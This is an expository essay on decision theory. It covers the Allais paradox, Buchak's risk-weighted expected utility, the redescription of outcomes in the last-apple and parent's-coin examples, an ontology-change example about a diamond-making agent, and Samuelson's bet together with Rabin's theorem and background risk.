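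Pawitan and Lee ask why he gave up C instead of A, since independence only requires the two choices to match. They think giving up A would have been more consistent. Suppose we change D so that ticket 1 pays nothing. C is then clearly better, as it pays $5 million on the ten tickets where D pays $1 million. Restoring the million on a single ticket seems too small a change to reverse this, so C should still beat D. But the same reasoning applies to A. If its ticket 1 paid nothing, A would clearly be worse than B, so restoring the million on that ticket shouldn't make it better than B.

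This argument relies on Savage's continuity axiom, which guarantees only that a change makes no difference if its probability is small enough, and one in a hundred may not be small enough. Expected utility theory permits either revision. She should choose A and D if $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to her as $1 million (counting winning nothing as 0), and B and C if it is worth more than that.

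Not everyone finds Savage's reasoning as persuasive as he did. In *Replies to Commentators*, Lara Buchak (2017) describes two experiments that MacCrimmon published in 1968. He asked people to choose between the gambles, then showed them one argument for the common choices and one from Savage's principle. He asked which was more logical. In the first experiment, only 40 per cent made the common choices, but 80 per cent preferred the argument for them. In the second, which presented the alternatives more qualitatively, the share who preferred that argument fell to 50 per cent. The results depend a good deal on presentation, but many people who have seen both arguments still side with Allais.

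### Buchak's alternative

Buchak argues that people who choose A and C may be rational, because they may reasonably care more about the worse possible outcomes. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed identifies the assumption that Buchak rejects, which she calls global neutrality. Under this assumption, improving one possible outcome of an act by a fixed amount of utility always makes the same difference to the act's value, regardless of how good that outcome already was or what the other outcomes are.

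Her theory starts from a different way of calculating expected utility. We start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. If we set the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 2, then B gives at least 1 with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.1. Its expected utility is 0 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.09, the same as by the usual method.

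Buchak applies a risk function, r, to each of these probabilities before multiplying. If the outcomes from worst to best have utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and P₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, P₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the gamble is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p for every probability between 0 and 1, the person is risk-averse, because possible improvements count for less. Buchak's standard example is r(p) = p². The four gambles then have the following values:

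- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- D: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121

A beats B and C beats D, as most people think they should.

For this risk function, a gamble's REU equals the average utility you would get by playing it twice and keeping the worse result. The two are equal because the chance that both results reach some level is the square of the chance that one does. The worse of two results from A is still a million dollars, while the worse of two from B is occasionally nothing and only rarely $5 million.

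But Buchak's rule isn't partition invariant. Thoma and Weisberg show this with a gamble that has an equal chance of yielding 0, 1 or 2. Its REU is (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9. Suppose we lump together the outcomes worth 0 and 1 and value them at the REU of an even chance of 0 or 1, which is (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4. The simplified gamble then has a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, so its REU is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Lumping the outcomes together in the same way under expected utility leaves the gamble's value at 1.

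We could get back to 5/9 by assigning 3/8 to the lumped outcome instead of 1/4. But if the remaining outcome were worth −1 instead of 2, the correct number would be 1/4 after all. No single number works for the lump in every gamble, because how much it contributes depends on what it appears with. (The rule does at least pass the Mars test. Splitting an outcome into two equally good ones makes no difference to its REU.)

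Buchak accepts this and says her theory applies only to the grand world. In *Replies to Commentators*, she counts it as an advantage that her theory requires people to know whether a prize has a fixed value or one that could vary widely, because she thinks this matters to the decision. Rachael Briggs has objected that people who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak rejects this objection in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Even if she is right that the extra work is worthwhile, the Allais gambles are a problem for her, because the calculation that made her theory attractive treated a million dollars as an outcome with a fixed value of 1.

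### Putting the rest of life back in

Thoma and Weisberg repeat the calculation with the rest of life included, keeping r(p) = p². They replace each prize with a normal distribution (a bell curve) over how good the person's life might turn out to be after winning it. The curves are centred on 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Gamble B, for example, becomes a 1 per cent chance of the curve at 0, an 89 per cent chance of the curve at 1, and a 10 per cent chance of the curve at 2.

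| Gamble | Expected utility | REU with fixed prizes | REU with the rest of life included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | about 0.887 |
| B | 1.09 | 0.9901 | about 0.900 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.02 | about −0.073 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.0121 | about −0.079 |

B is now better than A, and C is still better than D. Expected utility theory gives the same ranking with these utilities, so the theory that was supposed to explain the common choices no longer explains them.

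The worse-of-two picture helps explain why. Two lives drawn from gamble A both include a million dollars, but one will usually be luckier than the other. The worse of them is worth 0.887 on average, so the uncertainties of life lower the value of A by about 0.113. They lower the value of B by only about 0.09, because the prizes differ in about a fifth of pairs drawn from B. In those pairs, the smaller prize nearly always makes for the worse life, whether or not its owner was lucky in other ways. A was ahead of B by less than 0.01 before these uncertainties were included, so their smaller effect on B is enough to reverse the order.

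Thoma and Weisberg chose a standard deviation of 0.2 to be charitable to Buchak. This makes a million dollars worth five standard deviations, so a person must be more than 99.99997 per cent certain that her life without the money will be worse than she would expect it to be with the money. They then tried to recover the common choices by varying the model.

Greater aversion to risk doesn't produce a preference for both A over B and C over D. With r(p) = pˣ, as x increases from 1 to 10, A eventually overtakes B, but D overtakes C first. Even x = 2 is extreme. If utility is proportional to money, someone with that risk function would turn down a coin toss in which she could lose $100 or win $299. With x = 3, she would turn it down even if she could win $699.

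Increasing the standard deviation only increases B's lead. Reducing it to 0.1 restores the common choices for values of x from 2.05 to almost 2.9, but then the person has to be certain to about one part in 10²³ that misfortune won't harm her as much as the million benefits her. The range of suitable values of x shrinks as the standard deviation rises from 0.1. At 0.19 the range lies somewhere between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.2 no value of x works.

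Thoma and Weisberg also considered that rich people are less vulnerable to life's setbacks. With standard deviations of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three prizes, B is still slightly ahead of A, at 0.945 to 0.944. Some other combinations do produce the Allais choices, but only with very small standard deviations for the two large prizes and values of x between 2.1 and 2.7. Ordinary people make these choices all the time, so it would be strange if they could do so only with a risk function within a narrow range. Thoma and Weisberg admit that they examined only one family of risk functions and that there are surely more realistic ways to model a life. They have shown that the theory has trouble with the Allais choices in the grand world, but it may still be able to accommodate them.

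### Buchak's reply

Buchak gives two answers. One is that a better model of the grand world would recover the common choices. She thinks $5 million is probably worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people, and suggests 1.3 times. This lower value makes B less attractive, and with fixed prizes, A's lead over B grows from 0.0099 to 0.0169.

She also argues that the curves shouldn't be symmetrical. A million dollars makes the worst possibilities much less likely, so life with the money will probably be great, with a small and diminishing chance of being not very good, while life without it will probably be fine, with a small and diminishing chance of being great. With these skewed curves, she can recover the common choices at r(p) = p² with a spread of up to 0.17. At that spread, there is a 0.003 chance that life with a million will be worth less than 0.5, and the same chance that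 life without it will be worth more than 0.5.

The improvement is smaller than it looks. Her figure of 0.003 matches a skewed bell curve with a scale parameter of 0.17, but skewing a bell curve also narrows it, so the standard deviation is only about 0.106. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is about three in ten million. That is far higher than in the symmetrical model with a standard deviation of 0.1, but roughly the same as in the one with 0.2, which Thoma and Weisberg already thought required an implausible degree of certainty. Buchak has shown that the shape of the curve matters, but her model still requires people to be extraordinarily confident that a million dollars will improve their lives. She acknowledges that all these models are speculative, because nobody knows how most people who make the Allais choices think about the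 money.

Her other answer, which doesn't depend on the shape of anyone's prospects, is that in a thought experiment we ask people to set aside whatever the description doesn't mention. Someone who responds to a trolley problem by saying they would jump onto the tracks themselves hasn't accepted the set-up. We likewise ask people considering the Allais gambles to treat a million dollars as a stand-in for something valuable in itself, and not to worry that it might make them worse off. If they do this, there is nothing else in the grand world for the purposes of the case, and the calculation with fixed prizes is correct.

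Some evidence suggests that people do think of the gambles this way. They usually say they chose A because it involves no risk. Researchers have found the same pattern with grades and health, which are less obviously a means to something else. In a 2003 study by Oliver, 14 of 38 people made Allais-type choices about their health. But only seven of the 14 explained both choices, and only two of those seven gave reasons that clearly fit Buchak's theory. Two others seemed to treat losses differently from gains, and three gave a mixture of reasons.

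Buchak adds that her theory isn't undermined if people are wrong to see the gambles so simply. They are then applying good reasoning to a situation it doesn't fit, and her theory still explains why the reasoning is good where it does fit. This position is coherent, but it gives up some of the theory's appeal. The theory was supposed to vindicate people who take the certain million. But anyone actually offered these gambles has the rest of their life ahead of them, and unless Buchak can find a more plausible model of that life, her theory implies that taking the certain million is a mistake.

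A defender could try to avoid this by letting people decide how far ahead to look. Edward McClennen argued that anyone who evaluates risks has to stop looking ahead somewhere, and that the details of what lies beyond that point don't affect her evaluation. If she stops at the million dollars, then it is a final outcome for her, and A really is safe.

Thoma and Weisberg reply that the same person will care about what is in the box on other occasions, such as when she chooses a savings account or learns that she is ill. What she ultimately values would then have to change with the way her choice is described, which they expect most decision theorists to reject. McClennen is surely right that she has to stop somewhere, but perhaps only because her time is limited. If so, she would do better to simplify with expected utility. Its small-world answers match its grand-world answers, and Buchak thinks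 that, under plausible assumptions, her own theory recommends nearly the same choices as expected utility in the grand world. A person who accepts Buchak's theory could therefore follow it more closely by maximising expected utility in the small world than by applying the theory itself there.

### What the Allais gambles can support

The case still counts against expected utility theory. Its defenders can't reply that a million dollars is itself a gamble over how the rest of life goes, because partition invariance guarantees that including those details won't make choosing both A and C consistent with the theory. They could deny that the coarse outcomes are the same across the options, perhaps because winning nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a certain million. Otherwise they have to say, as Savage did, that the common choices are a mistake.

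A counterexample to expected utility theory isn't automatically evidence for a theory designed to accommodate it. An author can use a simplified case to support her theory only if the theory permits the simplification. Buchak's theory permits it only if nothing the person cares about is still uncertain once she has her prize. The Allais gambles are usually described without that condition.

Thoma and Weisberg mention a version in which God offers someone the gambles on the last day of her life and pays her in heavenly units of utility instead of dollars. If people would still choose A and C, Buchak would have a case that her theory allows her to use. But their answers would be harder to interpret, since nobody has ever faced such a choice. They might be judging it correctly, or they might be carrying over a preference for certainty from ordinary life, where getting a million dollars never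 makes anything else certain.

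## What if a preference depends on something the outcomes do not mention?

One defence of expected utility theory against the Allais gambles is that the listed outcomes leave out how bad it feels to win nothing after turning down a certain million. Economists and philosophers have used the same defence against many counterexamples to decision theory. It is very convincing in some cases, but if we used it freely enough, it would make any choice consistent with the theory.

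### The last apple

A dinner guest can take the last apple in the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) uses this example, among others, to argue that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent by looking only at the choices.

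In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) use x for taking nothing, y for taking a particular apple and z for taking the other.

- From x and y, she chooses x.
- From x, y and z, she chooses y.

No preference ordering produces both choices. A utility function would need u(x) > u(y) for the first and u(y) > u(x) for the second. The guest breaks Chernoff's condition, under which an option that someone rejects from a small menu should not become her choice when the menu grows. It is one of the weakest consistency rules in the field, and Sen had published a very similar one in 1971. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from a single ranking of the options, so it doesn't apply to the guest's choices, even though Chernoff's condition isn't one of its four axioms.

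The labels leave out the guest's manners. Suppose we distinguish three outcomes: taking an apple and leaving another (worth 2 to her), taking nothing (worth 1), and taking the last apple (worth 0). If the basket holds one apple, taking nothing is worth more to her than taking it, so she takes nothing. If it holds two, taking one is worth more than taking nothing, so she takes one. Her choices are the same as before, but they are no longer inconsistent.

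In *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) turn this repair into a general method. They group choices of the same option from different menus if those choices are equivalent given the person's concerns, and then treat each group as a separate option. Taking an apple from a basket of two is the same as taking one from a basket of ten, because either way she leaves at least one for others, but taking the only apple is different. They prove that this method never makes consistent choices inconsistent, and that it can make inconsistent ones consistent.

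Bossert and Suzumura keep the original outcomes and remove options from the menu. In their model, the norm rules out the last apple, so the guest who takes nothing had no other permissible option, and her choice doesn't show how she ranks apples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that this treats manners as if they could never be outweighed. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango, though he would never take the last pear. Redescribing the outcomes handles this case easily, because we can rank taking the last mango above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last pear.

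A menu can also change what a person believes. In an example from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957), a customer can have steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are available too, and the customer switches to steak. He thinks that only good restaurants serve snails or cook steak well. Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to him, a bad one 0 and the fish 6. If he thinks there is an even chance that the steak will be good, it is worth 5 and he orders the fish. If the snails raise that chance to 0.9, the steak is worth 9 and he orders it instead. Expected utility theory can account for the switch if we describe the steak as a gamble.

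### The parent's coin

A parent has two children, Ann and Ben, and a treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* credits the example to Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989). The example also applies to a social planner, so it is relevant to the work of John Harsanyi, who in 1955 imposed the axioms of expected utility on choices made for a whole society.

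The parent violates independence. Let A be Ann getting the treat and B be Ben getting it. She likes A at least as much as B, so under independence she should like a toss between A and A at least as much as a toss between B and A. But a toss between A and A is just A, so she should like giving the treat to Ann at least as much as tossing for it. She prefers the toss. Assigning utilities to A and B can't produce this preference either. If both are worth 1, the toss is worth 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1, which is no better than either. If one is worth more than the other, the toss still can't be better than both, because the average of two numbers is never higher than the larger one.

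The outcomes don't mention how a child came to get the treat. Suppose giving it outright is worth 1, whoever gets it, and giving it to the winner of a fair toss is worth 1.2. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.2, and she is right to prefer it. She no longer violates independence, because the toss leads to different outcomes from the two she could have chosen outright, so it isn't a mixture of them.

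This also explains why she tosses only once. Under the original description, if Ann wins, the parent is again choosing between giving Ann the treat and tossing for it, so she should again prefer to toss. According to *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, Machina answers that her preferences after the toss should take into account the risks people have already borne. With our numbers, giving Ann the treat is now worth 1.2, and another toss couldn't improve on that.

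Some economic models of fairness can't represent this parent's preference. *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems* points out that several well-known ones don't reflect a concern for fair chances when economists extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities. If a model assigns utility only to who ends up with what, it rates the toss no better than giving the treat to Ann.

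The parent might like the coin because it spares Ben's feelings, stops her from favouring Ann, or simply settles a choice she is indifferent about. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) separates these reasons by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. On its account, a rational arbitrator can strictly prefer a public toss if people care about procedures, but can't strictly prefer a secret one. That seems right if fairness matters only because of what the children know and feel. But a parent might think that Ben should have an equal chance whether or not he hears about it. In that case, a secret toss is also worth 1.2 to her.

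### What happens if we may add anything

The general strategy, as Baccelli and Mongin (2021) describe it in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, is to redescribe the outcomes so that the threatened axiom still holds. In the apple and coin cases, the added details are things people plausibly care about. But if we can add any detail we like, no pattern of preferences can count against the theory.

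The shopper preferred car B to car A, C to B, and A to C. Thoma explains that we can remove circular preferences like these by treating A as one outcome when the shopper compares it with B and as another when she compares it with C. From worst to best, she then ranks A-compared-with-B, B, C, and A-compared-with-C, and a utility function can represent that ranking.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider an extreme version in which every option includes the whole menu. Taking an apple from a basket of one apple and ten pears is then a different option from taking an apple from a basket of two apples and ten pears. Because no option appears on more than one menu, choices from different menus can never conflict. The consistency rules become impossible to break, so we could not use them to criticise the guest's choices, or to predict what she would take from one basket based on what she took from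 another.

Bossert and Suzumura's method also needs a limit. They allow any system of norms, including one that forbids everything except what a person actually chose, which would make any set of choices consistent. They claim only that we can include a norm in the theory once we know what it is, not that this one would be reasonable.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the traditional theory and Sen's criticism can coexist. They think the repairs leave the criticism untouched, because an economist can treat the last apple as a different outcome only if he already knows about the guest's manners. When her choices look inconsistent, either he has misdescribed her options or she really is inconsistent, and he can't tell which from the choices alone. Since there is no limit to what a person might care about, he can never be certain that his description includes all her concerns, so the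 most he can say is that she is inconsistent if it does.

### Broome's rule

Thoma sets out three rules for deciding when two outcomes are different.

- James Dreier: they are different if there are circumstances in which the person actually prefers one to the other.
- Philip Pettit: they are different if they differ in some quality she cares about, where caring about a quality is something more than having preferences among outcomes.
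- John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991): they are different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

Dreier's rule allows any distinction that the person has a preference about, however strange. Broome's rule is stricter and allows only distinctions that a person could reasonably have a preference about. Someone can reasonably prefer leaving an apple for someone else to taking the last one, so those are two outcomes. A parent can also reasonably prefer a fair procedure, so a treat given after a toss is a different outcome from one she gives outright. But having car A is the same outcome whatever the shopper compares it with, unless she can point to a difference between the comparisons that would justify preferring to have it in one rather than the other. If she can't, her preferences still form a circle and she is irrational.

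Broome also reaches this result another way, by letting us describe outcomes as finely as we like but holding that rationality requires people to be indifferent between some of them. If the shopper has to be indifferent between A-compared-with-B and A-compared-with-C, the shopper's preferences are circular again.

Broome's rule allows regret to be part of the outcome in the Allais gambles, since it is rational to prefer winning nothing without regret to winning nothing with it. Let nothing be worth 0, $1 million be worth 1, $5 million be worth v, and nothing after turning down a certain million be worth −k. The gambles then have these expected utilities:

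- A: 1
- B: 0.89 + 0.1v − 0.01k
- C: 0.1v
- D: 0.11

C beats D if v is more than 1.1, and A beats B if k is more than 10v − 11. So the common choices can maximise expected utility, but the regret may have to be very large, because B carries only a 1 per cent chance of it. If $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million, as Buchak suggested, the regret must be more than twice as bad as the $1 million is good, and if $5 million is worth twice as much, more than nine times as bad. Mild regret would be enough only for people who value the extra $4 million very little.

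The regret must also be about having turned down a certainty, not merely about having missed a million. In the version with numbered tickets, someone who chooses C and draws ticket 1 can see that D would have paid her a million. If that hurts as much as losing with B, then C is worth only 0.1v − 0.01k. Preferring C to D then requires 0.1v − 0.01k to be more than 0.11, but preferring A to B requires it to be less, so regret can't explain both preferences. Explaining the choices by regret therefore means making a claim about people's feelings that might be false, which at least makes it a better explanation than one that could fit any choice.

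### Does the rule assume too much?

Under Broome's rule, we have to judge which preferences are rational before we can apply the axioms. This goes beyond what decision theorists often say they do, which is to take a person's goals as given and ask only whether she pursues them coherently.

Broome thinks this is unavoidable. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of your finger. A moderate Humean adds that some *patterns* of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. Broome argues that this position is unstable. Someone with circular preferences can remove the circle by treating A-compared-with-B and A-compared-with-C as different outcomes. A moderate can't rule this out without criticising a preference between those two outcomes, which her Humean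 view forbids, so she ends up permitting every pattern.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that standard decision theory already assumes that the description of a decision includes everything that matters to the person. A moderate Humean can then say that the axioms apply to the options as the shopper sees them. If she doesn't care what alternatives car A was compared with, her preferences are circular and she has a reason to revise them. If she does care, the threat of losing money by trading in circles no longer gives her that reason, because she will think she got something for her money. Broome would call that preference irrational, whereas the Humean can only call it odd.

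This reply seems fine for someone checking her own preferences. It is less helpful when people disagree about a thought experiment, since a defender of the theory can always suggest that her opponents care about something the case left out. The defender should have to say what it is and give some evidence that they care about it. For the parent, she could ask whether tossing a two-headed coin would do just as well.

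### Outcomes that nobody could be offered

Putting more into the outcomes also causes a technical problem. Savage's theorem requires preferences over acts that lead to the same outcome whatever happens. Thoma's example is an act that would make her very happy even if the apocalypse came tomorrow. The theorem needs such acts however the outcomes are described, but adding detail to the outcomes can make some of these acts impossible in principle. For the parent, one such act would guarantee that Ann gets the treat by winning a fair toss, but a toss that Ann is certain to win isn't fair. The completeness axiom still requires the parent to compare this impossible act with all the others.

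We might be able to measure the value of fairness indirectly. Suppose that giving the treat outright is worth 1 to the parent and that losing it is worth 0, however it happens. If she is indifferent between giving it outright and holding a fair toss with a one-in-six risk of losing it, then a treat given after a fair toss is worth 1.2, because 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. But this calculation assumes that she values the risky toss at its expected utility, so it can't replace the missing proof.

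Richard Jeffrey's decision theory doesn't need these impossible acts. It treats acts, outcomes and states of the world all as propositions, and a person can have preferences among propositions without being able to bring each of them about in every state. But his theorem is weaker, because a person's preferences no longer determine a single set of probabilities, and the utilities are no longer unique up to scale and zero point.

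There is also the practical objection that allowing for regret in general would require splitting each prize into many outcomes, according to what the person could have had instead. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) discusses a book by Richard Bradley that largely endorses redefining the outcomes as a defence against Allais. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would also rather keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function. But he reports that Mongin and Baccelli think modelling regret this way would be "utterly unpractical", and he allows that they may be right. For some purposes, it may be easier to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule.

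Schwarz adds that Richard Pettigrew has shown how to rewrite Buchak's theory with the ordinary rule and a richer utility function. If so, Buchak's disagreement with expected utility theory is partly about whether to put the same information in the rule or in the utility function. We could say that the parent has an unusual attitude to lotteries over who gets the treat, or an ordinary attitude to lotteries over treats and fairness. Either way, we would need to know why the parent likes the coin to predict whether she would toss it in secret.

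### New kinds of outcome

The guest already cared about manners, so a better description only had to include them. But sometimes a person faces a new kind of outcome that her preferences have never covered. Stuart Armstrong discusses this problem for artificial agents whose picture of the world changes, which AI researchers call an ontology change. He thinks toy models give a misleading idea of why the problem is difficult.

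Armstrong's example is an agent that makes diamonds. All the carbon in its training was carbon-12, the most common form. It learned that carbon-12 in the shape of a diamond is good, and that other arrangements of carbon-12 and all other elements are bad. It then gets hold of some carbon-13, which is slightly heavier. It could treat carbon-13 like carbon-12, which is good when it forms a diamond, or like the other elements, which are always bad. Both rules fit its training perfectly. Armstrong concludes that there is no right answer, and that any method which produces one must rely on a hidden extra assumption.

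Armstrong argues that a more complicated agent could be better able to decide whether to accept carbon-13 diamonds. If it makes diamonds for a wedding ring, or to earn money for a company, we can ask whether carbon-13 diamonds would serve that purpose. Its other goals may also offer some guidance. An agent that also likes beauty could accept carbon-13, while one obsessed with purity could reject it. The agent or its designer may also have preferences about how its preferences should extend to new situations. The toy model leaves out these purposes, goals and preferences, which are the only things that could settle the question.

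Armstrong argues that starting with simple cases, which is how people learn most skills, fails when the simple case isn't a smaller version of the hard one. He draws a comparison with human experts, who often consider one course of action at a time and take the first that meets the constraints. Someone who studied them with a toy model of utility maximisation would be studying a different process. He therefore doesn't expect to find a formula for ontology changes, and thinks we have to work out how we want agents to handle them and build that in.

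The diamond case shows that preferences over one set of outcomes needn't determine preferences over another. It misleads only if we assume that agents with richer preferences are equally unable to extend them to new outcomes. But richer preferences don't guarantee an answer. An agent that wants both beauty and purity may have reasons both for and against carbon-13, and it may later have to decide what counts as beautiful in a world unlike the one it learned from.

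Similarly, suppose the dinner guest finds one whole apple in the basket and half of another. Her earlier choices don't settle whether the whole one counts as the last. If she avoids last apples so that the next guest will have something to eat, she can probably take it. If she only wants to avoid looking greedy, whether she can take it depends on who is watching.

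## What changes when a gamble is judged apart from a person's other risks?

Thought experiments about gambles usually state the prizes and the odds but leave out the other risks a person faces. In real life, someone considering a bet also has a job she might lose and savings that might shrink. Economists call this background risk, and it can change which bets she should take, even when the bets are unrelated to her job or savings.

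### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering some lunch colleagues a bet on a coin toss. Each could choose a side, and would win $200 if it came up and lose $100 if it didn't. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept if Samuelson let him make a hundred such bets.

One bet gains an average of $50, so a hundred gain an average of $5,000. The colleague would lose money overall only if he won 33 tosses or fewer, and the chance of that is about 0.0004. The most he could lose is $10,000, if he lost all hundred tosses.

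Samuelson proves that these two answers conflict with expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 tosses, he would rather not make the last one, however much money he has by then, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The colleague wanted a hundred bets because he would be virtually certain to come out ahead. Samuelson replies that the colleague must also consider how bad the unlikely losses would be. Someone who always chose whatever was more likely to leave her better off would accept a 51 per cent chance of winning a million dollars with a 49 per cent chance of losing a million. She could also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Samuelson thinks the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1. Together they would gain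 him $50 on average, as the original bet would. He could lose at most $100, and he would almost certainly lose nothing.

Not everyone accepts that the colleague made a mistake. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, reports that some behavioural economists think it wrong-headed to refuse a long series of good bets out of faith in expected utility theory. But the theory doesn't always require the colleague to refuse, because Samuelson's proof depends on the condition about wealth. Samuelson warns in a footnote that a long sequence may be worth accepting if single bets become acceptable at higher incomes.

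For example, suppose the colleague has exactly $10,000 and needs all of it for a payment next week, so each dollar below $10,000 matters 3.5 times as much to him as each dollar above it. One bet is then worth 1/2 × 200 − 1/2 × 350 = −75, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth −25, so he refuses those too, as the real colleague said he would. But three are worth about 56 and a hundred are worth almost 5,000, so he accepts either of those offers. These answers are consistent because, once he has won a toss, he can afford to lose the next one and still make his payment.

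### Rabin's theorem

Expected utility theory normally explains aversion to risk by assuming that an extra dollar is worth less to people when they are richer. That can explain why someone refuses a favourable small bet near one particular level of wealth, but someone who refuses it at every level has much stranger preferences. Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) proves that if the assumption explained even slight caution about small bets at every level of wealth, it would also imply absurd caution about large ones.

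Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*. If a person refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 whenever her wealth is below $300,000, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million whenever her wealth is below $290,000.

To see roughly why, suppose she refuses the small bet however rich she is. Winning $110 must then add less utility than losing $100 would take away. On average, each dollar she might win is therefore worth less than 10/11 as much as each dollar she might lose. Since no dollar is worth more than the one before it, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as one at the bottom. The same is true of each further $210. If her next dollar is worth 1 unit of utility, all the money she could ever win is worth at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) =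 210 × 11 = 2,310. But dollars become more valuable as she gets poorer, so losing $2,000 would take away more than 3,000 in utility, and no prize could persuade her to take an even chance of losing that much. The $12 million example requires a more careful version of this argument, because it assumes nothing about her choices above $300,000.

Some economists reply that the axioms of expected utility theory don't require outcomes to be levels of total wealth. If utility depends on gains and losses instead, and she refuses the small bet both when she has $50,000 and when she has $250,000, we learn only that losing $100 is worse for her than winning $110 is good. We can't combine the two refusals to work out how she values larger sums. This blocks the proof, but it greatly changes the theory as economists usually apply it. Someone who rises from $1,000 to $1,100 and someone who falls from $1,200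 to $1,100 have the same money to spend, but under the new theory their outcomes can have very different utilities.

Others have tried changing the rule for combining utilities with probabilities, but that may not be enough either. Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to many other theories.

### Putting the other risks back

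We can sometimes say that one gamble is better than another without knowing a person's attitude to risk. In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2018) gives the example of two tickets for a fair coin toss. One pays $1 for heads and the other pays $2 for tails.

| Ticket | Chance of at least $0 | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for heads | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
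| $2 for tails | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The tails ticket stochastically dominates the heads ticket, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for at least one amount. Anyone who wants more money, and doesn't care which side of the coin it comes from, should take the tails ticket, even though the heads ticket will pay more if the coin lands heads. This follows from expected utility theory, Buchak's theory and almost every other theory of rational choice.

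Samuelson's bet doesn't dominate refusing it, because refusing gives a better chance of ending up no poorer than before. But suppose the colleague's wealth is uncertain whatever he does, and follows a Laplace distribution with an average of $10,000 and a standard deviation of $1,000. This distribution has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a bell curve. His chances are then as follows.

| Final wealth of at least | If he refuses | If he takes the bet |
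|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| $10,000 | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| $12,000 | 3.0% | 3.2% |

Taking the bet also improves his chance of reaching any other amount, so now it dominates refusing. For example, the bet helps him reach $8,000 if he wins the toss and his other wealth is up to $200 below that target. It makes him miss the target if he loses the toss and his other wealth is less than $100 above it. Because the coin is fair, the bet improves his chances if his other wealth is more likely to fall in the $200 range below the target than in the $100 range above it.

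The lower range is twice as wide, so it is more likely unless the probability rises very steeply from the lower range to the upper one. With this distribution, the probability rises by about 15 per cent per $100 up to the average and then falls. The bet would dominate even if the probability rose by 61 per cent per $100, so a standard deviation of about $300 would have been enough for the bet to dominate.

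Suppose again that the colleague needs $10,000 for a payment, and that each dollar below that amount matters 3.5 times as much to him as each dollar above it. When he had exactly $10,000, the bet was worth −75 to him. With his wealth uncertain, it is worth about 92, because the coin is much less likely to decide whether he can pay. Someone who assumed that he valued every dollar equally would value the bet at 50 in both cases and conclude that he should take it, which is correct when his wealth is uncertain but wrong when he has exactly $10,000. So a simple utility function can give the right answer when a gamble is judged together with a person's other risks and the wrong answer when it is judged alone, even though his preferences are the same in both cases.

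This effect is very general. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if one gamble has a higher average than another, adding a suitable independent risk to both makes the first dominate the second. The risk needed depends on the two gambles. Mu and colleagues show that, when the choice is whether to accept a bet with a positive average, any background risk makes accepting dominate declining if it is large enough and has a sufficiently fat lower tail.

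Mu and colleagues measure the riskiness of a bet by R, the number for which the average of e^(−X/R) is 1, where X is the amount won or lost. For Samuelson's bet, R is about $208. They measure the background risk by S, which is 1 divided by the fastest proportional rate at which its probability density rises. For example, if the density never rises by more than 1 per cent per dollar, S is at least $100. Accepting the bet is dominant whenever R is at most S.

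### How much background risk is enough?

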